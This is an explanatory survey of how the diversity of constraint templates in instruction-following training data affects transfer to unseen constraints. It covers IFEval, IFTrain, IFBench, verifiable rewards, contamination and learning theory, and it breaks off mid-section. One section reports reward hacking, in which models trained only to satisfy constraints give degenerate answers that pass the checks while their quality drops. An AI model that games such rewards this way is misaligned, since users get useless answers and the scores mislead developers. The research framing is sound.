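# Diversity of constraint types in training data and transfer to unseen constraints

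## Constraints, templates and how models are trained on them

Users often attach conditions to their requests to large language models, such as using at most 100 words, avoiding commas, or writing every third word in French. Researchers call the ability to meet such conditions precise instruction following. Developers train models for it directly, often with prompts whose answers a computer program can check.

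A developer might train a model on word limits and required keywords, and a user might then ask it to alternate questions and statements, which no training example required. The model may comply because training has made it better at following constraints in general, or it may write a fluent answer with no questions because it learned only to count words and insert keywords. If it fails, the developer can add new kinds of constraint to the training data or more examples of the old kinds. Adding a new kind takes more work, since someone has to think of it, word it and usually program a check for it. Ordinary datasets rarely show which remedy works better, because a set with K kinds and m examples of each holds N = K × m examples, so adding kinds tends to add examples too.

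### The vocabulary

A constraint is an explicit requirement on the response, added to the user's task. In "summarise this article in at most three sentences", the summary is the task and the limit is the constraint. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) defines an instruction as a task description x and a set of constraints C = {c₁, …, cₙ}. Under this definition, a response follows the instruction only if it meets every constraint.

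A constraint template is a reusable constraint with blanks in it. For example, "Answer with at least {N} words" is one template, whatever number fills the blank. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines a type as the template behind the check, so a different keyword or number does not make a new type. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats different wordings, such as "write 450 to 500 words" and "your response must contain 450 to 500 words", as variants of a single constraint. Without a convention like these, a count of constraint types means very little, because a script could turn one word-limit template into a thousand "types". Related templates form a constraint category, such as length or keywords. "Constraint type" is a loose term for either a template or a category.

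A short program can check whether a response meets a hard constraint, but a person or a language model has to judge whether it meets a soft one. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) lists "exactly 100 words" as hard and a required emotional tone as soft. Zhou and colleagues used only hard constraints because there is no clear standard for when a response satisfies an instruction like "write with a funny tone".

A verifier is the program or model that checks whether a response meets a constraint. *VerIF* (2025) found code more accurate than a language model on hard constraints (length, format, keywords) and less accurate on soft ones (style, content). For soft constraints, *Instructions are all you need* (2025) instead trained a classifier to predict whether a response meets them.

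A simple program can misjudge even a hard constraint. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has followed the instruction by any sensible reading, but the formatting asterisks make an exact text match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score, which counts only responses that pass as written, and a loose score, which also counts those that pass with the formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed. The loose score avoids some false failures but creates some false passes, since cutting the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. GPT-4 passed 76.9 percent of prompts on the strict score and 79.3 percent on the loose one, so a two-point gap between two papers may come solely from the choice of score.

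### From a request to a reward

To add a constraint to the request "Write a recipe for tiramisu", the developer picks a template, "Answer with at most {N} words", draws a value for N, say 150, and appends the completed sentence to the request. The dataset stores the prompt with the name of a checking function and the value 150. The function counts the words in the model's response and returns 1 if there are 150 or fewer and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write a reference recipe.

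The developer may then append a second constraint, such as a ban on commas. Some pairs conflict, since a response can hardly have five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, keep a list of conflicting constraints for this reason. They draw their requests at random from a public instruction dataset, append one to six constraints depending on the experiment, and use about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts in most runs.

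With n constraints on one prompt, their reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the verifier's result for constraint i, and wᵢ is its weight, which they write as a product of two factors. With weights of 1, a tiramisu recipe of 140 words with six commas gets 1 + 0 = 1 out of 2. Other groups compute the reward from these checks differently. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, average the results, which gives 0.5. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also uses the fraction of constraints satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 10. Wei and colleagues require every constraint to pass, so the same recipe would get 0.

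None of these rewards depends on the quality of the recipe. The one-word response "Cake" has fewer than 150 words and no commas, so it earns full marks. Real models produce similar answers. When Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Judging models scored that response 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

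Rewarding a model only for satisfying constraints can make its responses worse. Across five training setups with small models, Yoon and colleagues found that this raised the average constraint score on IFBench, a benchmark of constraints left out of training, from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, but lowered average response quality from 4.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It complicates every result about transfer, because a model can improve on unseen constraints while its answers become less useful to people.

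### IFEval and IFTrain

Most experiments on hard constraints draw on two pools of templates. Zhou and colleagues at Google published one of them, IFEval, in 2023 as a test with 25 templates in nine categories and 541 prompts. Wei and colleagues count 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three. Typical templates are "Answer with at least / around / at most {N} words", "Highlight at least {N} sections in your answer" and "Wrap your entire response with double quotation marks". The format category has six templates, keywords and length have four each, and language and punctuation have one each, so removing a category may remove six templates or only one.

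IFEval was soon used for training as well. In *Tülu 3*, a report on an open family of models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) combined IFEval's templates with new requests to make 14,973 training prompts, and wrote a checking function for each template. A high IFEval score may therefore reflect practice on the same templates that appear in the test.

Pyatkin and colleagues responded with IFTrain, a set of 29 further templates meant only for training. They include "Enclose every word in your response within square brackets", "Include a palindrome in your response" and a rule that every sentence must end with a given word. Several others make the model copy all or part of the prompt. The two pools together hold 54 templates. The public training set that Yoon and colleagues used mixes them in 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, so each template appears well over a thousand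 times on average.

A model that trains on all 54 templates practises fewer than 54 distinct skills, because at least five of the 29 additions closely resemble templates in IFEval. Both pools have templates for fixing how often a given word appears, fixing how often a given letter appears, including a keyword, excluding a word, and splitting the response into paragraphs with a row of asterisks. The IFTrain versions differ in detail, and the differences can make a template harder. For example, IFTrain may require an exact count where IFEval also allows "at least", or forbid a word taken from the request itself.

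### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to make a prewritten response to a prompt more probable. The quality of the data depends on who or what wrote the responses. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write 29,980 instructions and responses covering IFEval's 25 templates.

Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Verifiers can be used to build the pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled responses from five models, then paired a response that met every constraint with one that failed at least one. Each pair needs a response that meets every constraint, but the five models managed this in only 6 to 26 percent of cases. More than half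 of those successes were on prompts with just one constraint, so pairs built this way come disproportionately from easy prompts.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses, so the training data doesn't need to include any. A verifier scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in Tülu 3, which gives a reward of 10 for a verified response and 0 otherwise. Recent recipes are similar. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a binary reward and 14,000 synthetic prompts whose constraints Python can check.

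Most of the constraint studies run RLVR with GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, 16 in Pyatkin and colleagues' setup. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO then gives each response a relative score by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four tiramisu recipes earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so their relative scores are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the model more likely to write the first recipe and less likely to write the last.

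Choosing a sum or an average as the reward formula makes no difference to these relative scores when the weights are equal, because every response in a group faces the same number of constraints and the division cancels the scale. Requiring every constraint to pass does make a difference. If the four recipes earn 1, 1, 1 and 0 under the sum, the model still learns to avoid the last one. Under the all-or-nothing rule, all four get 0, so their relative scores are also 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* discards such groups. The model also learns nothing from a template it never satisfies, whichever formula the developer picks, so the number of templates in a dataset is an upper limit on the number the model learns from.

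The choice of training method affects performance on familiar constraints more than on new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues ran DPO and GRPO separately on the same starting model with the same prompts. On IFEval, whose templates were in the training data, GRPO scored 89.7 percent and DPO 79.7 percent. On IFBench, which tests new constraints, GRPO scored 30.6 percent and DPO 29.3 percent.

Developers usually apply the methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model family, has supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then RLVR. This complicates the study of transfer, because a template left out of the last stage may not be new to the model. Many of Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments start from the Tülu 3 model after DPO, which had already trained on IFEval's templates in both earlier stages. In this literature, "unseen" nearly always means only that a constraint is absent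 from the training data under study.

### Four kinds of novelty

Test constraints can differ from training constraints by a little or a lot. The table runs from the nearest case to the farthest.

| What is new at test time | Example in training | Example at test |
|---|---|---|
| The value in a known template | At most 20 to 40 sentences | At most 1 to 20 sentences |
| The template, in a known category | A limit on words | A set number of paragraphs |
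| The whole category | Length and keyword constraints | No commas |
| The move from hard to soft | Anything a program can check | A funny tone |

The first row comes from an experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues, who filled the blank with values from separate ranges in training and testing. The opening example, alternating questions and statements, belongs in the third row. A program could check it at least roughly, but neither IFEval nor IFTrain has a category for the mix of sentence types.

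The order is a rough guide, and it is least reliable in the middle because it depends on how people chose to define the categories. Pyatkin and colleagues put the IFTrain template that limits the number of letters under "count", while Wei and colleagues put it under "letters". IFEval's rule that a response must finish with an exact phrase is in a category for beginnings and endings, and IFTrain's rule that it must finish with a given word is in a category called "last word". A model that moves from one of these rules to the other counts as moving to a new category, though it needs almost the same skill for both. Moving from a word limit to a rule about the first word of the third paragraph looks like a much bigger step, but both rules are in IFEval's length category.

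The last row also differs from the others because the verifier changes along with the constraint. A language model that judges tone makes errors and has biases, unlike a program that counts sentences, which gives the same result every time. When a model trained on hard constraints scores poorly on soft ones, the judge's errors and biases may account for part of the gap.

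## Tests made of constraints left out of training

Measuring transfer requires a test whose templates the model has not been trained on. Researchers usually write new templates, check that a program can grade them, and keep them out of the training data. The best-known such test is IFBench, which grew out of an earlier, smaller one.

### IFEval-OOD

Tülu 3 had been trained on IFEval's templates, so in 2024 Lambert and colleagues built a second test, IFEval-OOD, from new ones. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. They asked a group of researchers for ideas and added their own, producing 52 templates in six categories.

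For 41 of these templates, the researchers attached the constraint to ten requests from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Human annotators then removed combinations that made no sense. For instance, a request to paraphrase a single sentence with no names in it cannot go with a demand for 23 different people's names. If fewer than five prompts remained for a template, the researchers paired it with more requests by hand. The other eleven templates are complete prompts with no blanks, such as an instruction to count from 10 to 50 but print only the multiples of 7.

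Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 percent on IFEval but 24.3 percent on IFEval-OOD. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 26.1 percent on IFEval-OOD. Larger models did only somewhat better, with 27.8 percent for Tülu 3 70B and 34.5 percent for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Lambert and colleagues suggested that models with high IFEval scores had probably overfitted to its constraints, which made it hard for them to generalise to new ones.

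Another experiment in *Tülu 3* is better evidence than these scores. Lambert and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning without their "persona" data, a synthetic set that includes the examples GPT-4o wrote for IFEval's templates. The IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6 percent, while the IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0 percent. The removed data had therefore improved performance only on the practised templates. Each comparison uses a single test, so a difference in difficulty between the two tests cannot explain the 19-point drop.

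The experiment is limited because the persona data also contained maths and coding problems, and because a model that passes only 18 percent of prompts may be too weak to show a small benefit. Training on IFEval's templates neither improved nor reduced performance on new constraints, so the result supports only half of the overfitting hypothesis.

### How IFBench is built

Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, released IFBench in 2025. They collected constraints that users had tried with language models, wrote others to cover core skills, and kept those that a short Python function could check. They assigned 58 templates to the test and 29 to the training pool, IFTrain. A comparison of the published lists shows that 49 of the test templates come from IFEval-OOD. They dropped three others from that set and added nine new ones, some of which form a new category for copying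 text.

| Category | Templates | Example | Score of Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | Put an emoji at the end of every sentence | 35.2% |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number | 7.0% |
| Custom | 11 | List Africa's countries in reverse alphabetical order | not given |
| Count | 9 | Write every third word in French | 45.3% |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question | not given |
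| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence two words longer than the last | 13.3% |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed | not given |

The researchers made the 300 test prompts by adding one or two constraints to WildChat requests that were left out of the collection's public release. Neither the request nor the constraint should therefore have appeared in a model's training data. Annotators checked that each request and constraint fit together, and the researchers looked for prompts on which a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both.

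That is only about five prompts per template, too few for IFBench to show reliably which templates a model can handle. If the prompts are a random sample of possible ones, an overall score of 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of nearly six points either way. Some prompts in the custom category also test more than the ability to follow constraints. One asks for the European capitals north of 45 degrees, sorted by latitude, and a model may fail it because it gets the latitudes wrong.

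Like IFEval, IFBench has strict and loose scores. Liquid AI, which runs the test on its own dashboard, says the loose score checks eight edited versions of a response and passes the prompt if every constraint holds in at least one of them. This matters most for constraints about position. If a response has to start with a verb, one that opens with "Here is your recipe:" fails on the strict score but may pass on the loose one.

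The test also comes in two forms. In the one-turn form, the request and the constraint arrive in the same message. In the multi-turn form, the model sees a request, an answer to it, and then a message asking for a rewrite that meets the constraint. Scores can differ greatly between the two forms. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one-turn constraint prompts, it scored 45.9 percent on the one-turn form and 71.7 percent on the multi-turn form. The corresponding model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on the one-turn form, with 55.8 percent compared to 50.0 percent on the multi-turn form. Published IFBench scores are usually for the one-turn form.

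### Novelty and difficulty

In the first IFBench results, models scored far lower than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 percent on IFEval and 28.9 percent on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench, while some models with only two billion parameters were passing 80 percent on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's small set of constraints.

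The gap between the two tests cannot establish that, because IFBench's constraints are harder as well as newer. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging ones. Avoiding commas would probably be easier than writing a paragraph using only words of prime length, even for a model trained equally on both. In the table, Tülu 3 8B after DPO passed 45.3 percent of the count constraints and 7.0 percent of the word constraints, although its developers had trained it on neither. Some of that difference may come from how closely each category resembles IFEval's templates, but much of it surely comes from difficulty.

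A reference model would separate the two causes. Suppose a developer trains model M on IFEval's templates, then trains model R from the same starting point, with the same method and the same number of prompts, on IFBench's templates. The requests and the values in the blanks must differ from those in the test, so that R practises the constraints without seeing the answers. Both models then take IFBench:

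cost of novelty = R's score − M's score

Suppose M scores 28.9 percent, as Tülu 3 8B did. If R scores 85 percent, novelty lowers M's score by 56 points and the overfitting diagnosis is right. If R scores only 40 percent even after training on the tested constraints, novelty lowers M's score by 11 points and most of the original gap comes from difficulty. Pyatkin and colleagues report no such reference model, so the size of novelty's effect on their 2025 results is unknown.

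Random splits would answer the question more thoroughly. IFEval, IFTrain and IFBench together have 112 templates. A researcher could divide them at random into five groups and train five models, each with a different group left out. They could then compare the score on each template when it was in training with the score when it was not, which would control for differences in difficulty between templates. Similar templates would have to stay in the same group so that the ones left out were new to the model. The existing split doesn't ensure this, because most of the test templates were already used for testing before anyone wrote the training templates.

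Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, took 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint templates and placed one to three of them in conversations with four to ten user messages. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 generated each conversation. To exclude impossible tasks, the researchers kept a conversation only if the model that generated it met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. The best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still passed only 48.4 percent of the tasks. Seven open-weight models that were also tested on IFBench scored about half as much on the new test, even though its templates were no less familiar to them.

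The number of constraints explains part of the fall. Across the 14 models, the average pass rate was 33.4 percent with one constraint, 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. Conversation length had no detectable effect. Letting a model reason before answering had a large effect. Qwen3.5 27B rose from 22.3 to 37.6 percent when Xu and colleagues switched its reasoning on, with no further training. A gain of 15 points from reasoning alone means the model could already recognise the unfamiliar constraints but needed to plan and count before answering. Lack of reasoning may also explain some of the low IFBench scores of 2025, since many of the models in that comparison answered without reasoning first.

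The persona-data experiment is still evidence against the view that models had learned a general skill from IFEval's templates. The drop from 82.4 to 28.9 percent, which people usually cite, is much weaker evidence against it.

### Scores since 2025

In August 2025, the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, a combined score for overall ability. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, published a set of the company's results in May 2026. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 78.0 percent and GPT-5.5 with 75.9 percent. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 percent each. The top score had risen by less than half a point in six months. The margin of error is about four points, so the three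 leaders are tied.

Small models have come close to them. NVIDIA gives its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, about 72 percent on the loose score.

These figures are only roughly comparable with those from 2025. Artificial Analysis uses the loose score and averages five attempts at each of 294 prompts, while Liquid AI runs all 300. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from its index in June 2026, in a revision that gave more weight to tasks in which models act as agents, but it still runs the test on new models.

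In the May results, IFBench scores clustered by developer and did not follow the order of the Intelligence Index, which is odd for a test of general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the index at 57 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent on IFBench, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in a group of Claude models that scored between 54.3 and 58.6 percent. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that complex instruction following overlaps little with the abilities most developers train for and rarely improves as a by-product of other progress. If he is right, an IFBench score depends heavily on how much a developer trains for constraints of this kind and is a poor guide to how well a model adapts to unfamiliar requests in general.

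*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model whose reinforcement learning began with about 180 steps on constraints that a program can check. The model uses only three billion parameters at a time, yet after this stage it scored 83.1 percent on IFBench, level with the best models on the public leaderboard. Its final score was 82.9 percent, against 70.2 percent for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size. However, Qwen scored 60.0 percent and NVIDIA's model 45.3 percent on MultiChallenge, which tests for failures such as forgetting an instruction from earlier in a conversation.

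More constraint types cannot explain all of that success. For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues reused the constraint data from an earlier NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same pretrained base and scored 71.5 percent, 11 points lower. They fixed some formatting errors in the data, trained the model only in its reasoning mode, and discarded prompts on which all sampled responses passed or all failed. They also used different data for supervised fine-tuning, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

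### Whether a high score still shows transfer

IFBench's templates could become training data, as IFEval's did, because they and their checking functions are public. A developer could attach the 58 test constraints to new requests to produce as many training prompts as needed. Xu and colleagues used a similar pipeline to make more than a thousand new test tasks. The usual contamination check looks for test prompts in the training data, and it might find nothing because the requests and values would all be different. But the model would have practised every constraint in the test, so its score would no longer measure transfer to new templates.

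Most of the templates were also public before IFBench. The 49 from IFEval-OOD appeared in full in the appendix to *Tülu 3* in November 2024, so a model from early 2025 could have been trained on them.

Even the official training pool overlaps with the test. One template is the same in both lists, and several others are close relatives:

| IFTrain, for training | IFBench, for testing |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a set position in a set sentence | The same |
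| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Repeat the request unchanged | Repeat the request with its first word changed |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Start and end the response with the same word | Start and end each paragraph with the same word |

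A model that trains on IFTrain and then passes these six test templates has shown little transfer, and in the first row it has only handled new values in the blanks. However, the overlap is too small to account for the progress since 2025. The six templates are about a tenth of the test, so going from zero to a perfect score on them would add roughly ten points, while the best scores are more than 50 points above Tülu 3 8B's.

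Recent training reports leave the larger question open. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) takes its constraints from IFEval's list and from the "IF-Bench-Train taxonomy", its name for IFTrain. Yang and colleagues name only one template for Nemotron-Cascade 2, which asks for one keyword once and another twice, and it is also from IFTrain. They probably used a dataset that NVIDIA describes as WildChat requests combined with instructions from Open-Instruct, since its description nearly matches theirs. Pyatkin and colleagues did their training in the Open-Instruct code base, while the code for the IFBench test is in a separate repository. This suggests, but does not prove, that the instructions came from the training templates.

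Other descriptions are vaguer. NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, a catalogue of training and test environments, has an entry for "IFEval and IFBench-style instruction following", separate from the entry for the IFBench test. "IFBench-style" could mean IFTrain, which comes from the same paper, or imitations of the test templates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a 24.7 percent gain on IFBench during reinforcement learning and calls the test "held-out". The training prompts combined constraints with WildChat requests, as IFBench's own prompts do. A test can be called "held-out" if its prompts were kept out of training, but a claim about transfer also requires keeping out its templates and close copies of them.

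None of these documents reports training on IFBench's 58 test templates, but they do not rule it out, because they describe their training constraints by origin or style instead of listing them. The training constraints for the leading closed models, such as Grok 4.3, are not public. A high IFBench score in late 2026 therefore shows that a model can meet these 58 constraints, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether it learned to do so from other constraints, because they cannot see most of the training data.

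Developers could settle whether a model was trained on a test's constraints by publishing their template lists. Testers could also write a similar, equally difficult constraint for each old one and keep the new ones private. For example, IFBench has a constraint that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and the new version could go through the alphabet backwards. A model that learned the general skill should do about equally well on both, while one that practised the IFBench version would do noticeably worse on the new one.

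## Separating the number of constraint types from the amount of data

A fair test of breadth compares models trained on datasets of equal size but with different numbers of templates. Suppose a developer has 54,000 requests and attaches one constraint to each. With 5 templates, each template appears in 10,800 prompts. With all 54 templates from IFEval and IFTrain, each appears in 1,000. The developer then tests both models on templates that were in neither training set. If the second model scores higher, adding 49 templates helped more than adding 9,800 examples of each of the original 5. *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) reports the clearest experiment of this kind, using artificial rewriting rules in place of constraints.

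Because N = K × m, changing K also changes N or m. The fixed-size experiment holds N constant, so it measures the combined effect of adding templates and reducing the number of examples of each. A developer with a fixed training budget faces the same trade-off. A tie could mean that the extra templates added nothing, or that their benefit was cancelled by the loss from having fewer examples of each. A third model, trained on 5 templates with only 1,000 examples each, would help to distinguish these explanations. If it does as well as the 5-template model with 10,800 examples each, the extra examples added nothing, and a tie between the two full-size models would mean that the extra templates added nothing either.

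### Two weaker designs

Two other designs are easier to run, but they change the amount of data along with the number of templates.

| Design | Narrow run | Broad run | What differs besides K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 5 × 10,800 = 54,000 | 54 × 1,000 = 54,000 | Examples per template |
| Adding templates with their data | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 54 × 1,000 = 54,000 | Total data |
| Removing a category with its data | 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 | 54 × 1,000 = 54,000 | Total data and the skills practised |

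In the second row, the broad run has almost eleven times as much data, so the extra data alone could explain its higher score. Pyatkin and colleagues added between 5 and 25 IFEval templates to the 29 in IFTrain. Their comparison has the same weakness unless they kept the total number of prompts constant.

The third row removes IFEval's four length templates and their 4,000 prompts. If the score on length constraints falls, the model has transferred imperfectly from the other categories. A fall in the overall IFEval score is harder to interpret, because IFEval includes length constraints, which the model was not trained on. The developer can at least replace the missing prompts by giving each of the 50 remaining templates 1,080 prompts.

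Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, show how comparing datasets of equal size can change a conclusion. They had a language model write training questions that linked several facts from legal contracts. When a program chose the chain of facts beforehand, 94.5 percent of the questions passed a quality check, compared with 22.0 percent for randomly chosen chains. This gave them 80,000 usable examples instead of 18,000, and the larger set produced a better model. When they trained on 18,000 examples of each kind, the two models performed about equally well, so the advantage came from the amount of data rather than from better chains.

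### What else has to stay the same

The equation N = K × m applies when each prompt has one constraint, which is rare in practice. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), for example, describes a training set with 26 constraint types and one to six constraints per prompt, most often three to five. At an average of four, 54,000 prompts contain 216,000 constraints, so each of 54 templates appears 4,000 times instead of 1,000. A run with only five templates could not include prompts that combine six different ones. Practice with combinations may improve a model, so the simplest remedy is to use one constraint per prompt in every run.

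The average difficulty of the templates should also be about the same in each run. A developer who starts with IFEval's templates and adds IFTrain's may be adding harder constraints as well as more of them. The starting model's pass rate on each template roughly measures its difficulty, so the developer can choose sets with similar average pass rates.

Every new template brings a new checking function, which may contain errors, so a broad run can have less accurate rewards than a narrow one. In *VerIF*, training with the full verifier led to a score of 84.5 percent on IFEval, while removing part of it or using a weaker judging model led to scores between 74.7 and 81.7 percent. Changing the verifier alone lowered the score by up to 9.8 points, which could easily hide the effect of breadth or be mistaken for it.

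Training steps and samples per prompt determine how many responses the model learns from. With 16 samples per prompt, one pass through 54,000 prompts produces 864,000 responses. All runs need the same number of responses. The developer should also decide in advance which checkpoint to test, because picking the best of many checkpoints favours the run with the noisiest scores.

Even then, the runs may not receive equal amounts of useful feedback. GRPO gets no training signal from prompts on which every response passes, and a model trained on five templates may master them early, while one trained on 54 may still have something to learn. The broad run would then do better partly because it wasted less data. That is a practical advantage of breadth, but it is not evidence that breadth produces a more general skill. Researchers could check for this by reporting how many prompts in each run produced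 a mixture of passes and failures.

The requests should also be identical, with only the attached constraints changed. Otherwise one model might practise mostly on recipes and another on programming questions. Some constraints do not fit some requests, however, and if the developer discards the bad combinations, each template ends up with a different selection of requests. It is safer to keep only requests that suit every template.

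The last choice is which K templates to use. There are 3,162,510 ways to pick 5 templates from 54. One set might contain five ways of counting words, while another might cover length, copying, keywords, punctuation and capital letters. The result of a single run may depend more on which five templates were picked than on there being five, so the experiment needs several random sets.

Even with random sets, six IFTrain templates match or closely resemble templates in IFBench. A random set of five contains none of these six about 54 percent of the time, while the full set of 54 always contains all of them. The broad model would therefore have an advantage even if it learned nothing general. The developer should remove the six templates from the pool before drawing any sets, which leaves 48.

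### What the theory of learning from many tasks predicts

Theorists have studied a similar problem for decades, usually with a "task" in place of a constraint template. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) assumes that tasks come from a probability distribution Q. The learner draws K tasks from Q and m examples of each. It uses them to find features that help with all the tasks, then applies those features to a new task from Q. Baxter cites an experiment in which a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and used it to learn 2,600 others.

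For a neural network, Baxter proves that two conditions together are enough for good transfer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they are:

K ≥ W/ε²

m ≥ (r + W/K)/ε²

Here W is the number of weights that compute the shared features, r is the number of features, and ε is the allowed gap between the average error on the training examples and the expected error on new tasks. If both conditions hold, the gap is at most ε with high probability. The first condition does not contain m, so in this theorem more examples per task cannot make up for too few tasks. The second condition becomes easier to meet as K grows, because examples from all the tasks are used to learn the same features. With W = 1,000 and r = 10, the term in brackets is 210 for 5 tasks and about 29 for 54.

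These numbers are only illustrations. With the same W and an ε of 0.1, the first condition requires about 100,000 tasks, and language models have billions of weights. Still, 54 templates may be enough, because the theorem gives an amount that suffices and a model may need far less. The theorem also bounds only the average error over new tasks. If that average is 10 percent, the error could still be 50 percent or more on up to a fifth of the tasks, so a model could transfer well on average and fail completely on some constraints.

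Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replace the random draw with a condition on how well the training tasks cover the shared features. Their bound, again without constants and logarithms, can be written as:

excess error ≤ (1/ν) × √(C_H/N + C_F/m) + √(C_F/s)

The excess error is how much worse the learner does on a new task than the best possible predictor. C_H measures the complexity of the shared features, C_F the complexity of the part specific to each task, and ν the diversity of the tasks. The learner also gets s examples of the new task.

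Raising K at fixed N improves this bound only if the added tasks raise ν enough to compensate for having fewer examples per task, since C_H/N stays the same and C_F/m gets larger. In an earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues, which Tripuraneni and colleagues discuss, adding tasks appears to help by itself, because the main term falls with the number of tasks and does not depend on the number of examples per task. Both bounds are upper limits on error, so they cannot be used to predict which run would perform better in a real experiment.

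Formally, the training tasks are diverse if any set of features that works nearly as well as the true one on them also works nearly as well on every new task of interest. For each alternative set of features:

worst extra error on new tasks ≤ (average extra error on training tasks)/ν + a small constant

A low ν means the learner can do well in training with features that fail later. In the simplest case, each task is a list of r numbers measuring how much it uses each feature, and ν depends on the feature direction that the tasks cover least.

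Suppose there are two features, counting and copying, and each template uses one of them. With 54 counting templates, ν is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee about copying. With one template of each kind, ν is 1/2. With 53 counting templates and one copying template, ν is 1/54, because so little of the training involves copying. By this measure, two templates can be more diverse than 54, so the number of templates is a poor measure of diversity, especially since IFEval and IFTrain contain near-duplicates.

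Constraint data break several assumptions behind these results:

- **The source of the tasks.** Baxter's training and test tasks come from the same distribution. IFBench's templates are deliberately different and harder, so they are not a random sample from the same source as the training templates.
- **Examples of the new task.** Both theories let the learner see examples of the new task before it is tested. A language model usually gets only the wording of a new constraint, so s is 0 and the last term of the second bound is infinite.
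- **The inputs.** Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs. Constraint prompts violate this when different templates go with different requests, and the text of the constraint is itself part of the input.
- **The method of learning.** The theorems describe a learner that finds the best fit to labelled examples. RLVR starts from a model that already has many useful features, and rewards responses that the model wrote itself.

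The theory is still useful for designing the experiment. In *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) studied how to divide a fixed budget of examples between more tasks and more examples per task, using an algorithm that trains a model to adapt to new tasks from a few examples. For a simple regression problem, they proved that the best number of examples per task does not depend on the budget, provided the budget is large enough and the learning rate is small. In image classification, the best number settled at about 7 images per class on one dataset and 10 on another. Once the best number is constant, any additional data should go entirely to new tasks.

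If constraints behave similarly, the score would rise with K at first, then fall as each template gets too few examples. Comparing only 5 and 54 templates could miss the peak, so the experiment should include intermediate values such as 10 and 27. Cioba and colleagues also found that hard tasks needed more examples each when trained separately, which is another reason to match difficulty. But when they mixed easy and hard tasks, giving more of the data to the easy ones worked slightly better.

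### How large a difference a 300-prompt test can detect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's prompts as a random sample from a much larger set. When each response simply passes or fails, the standard error of the score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

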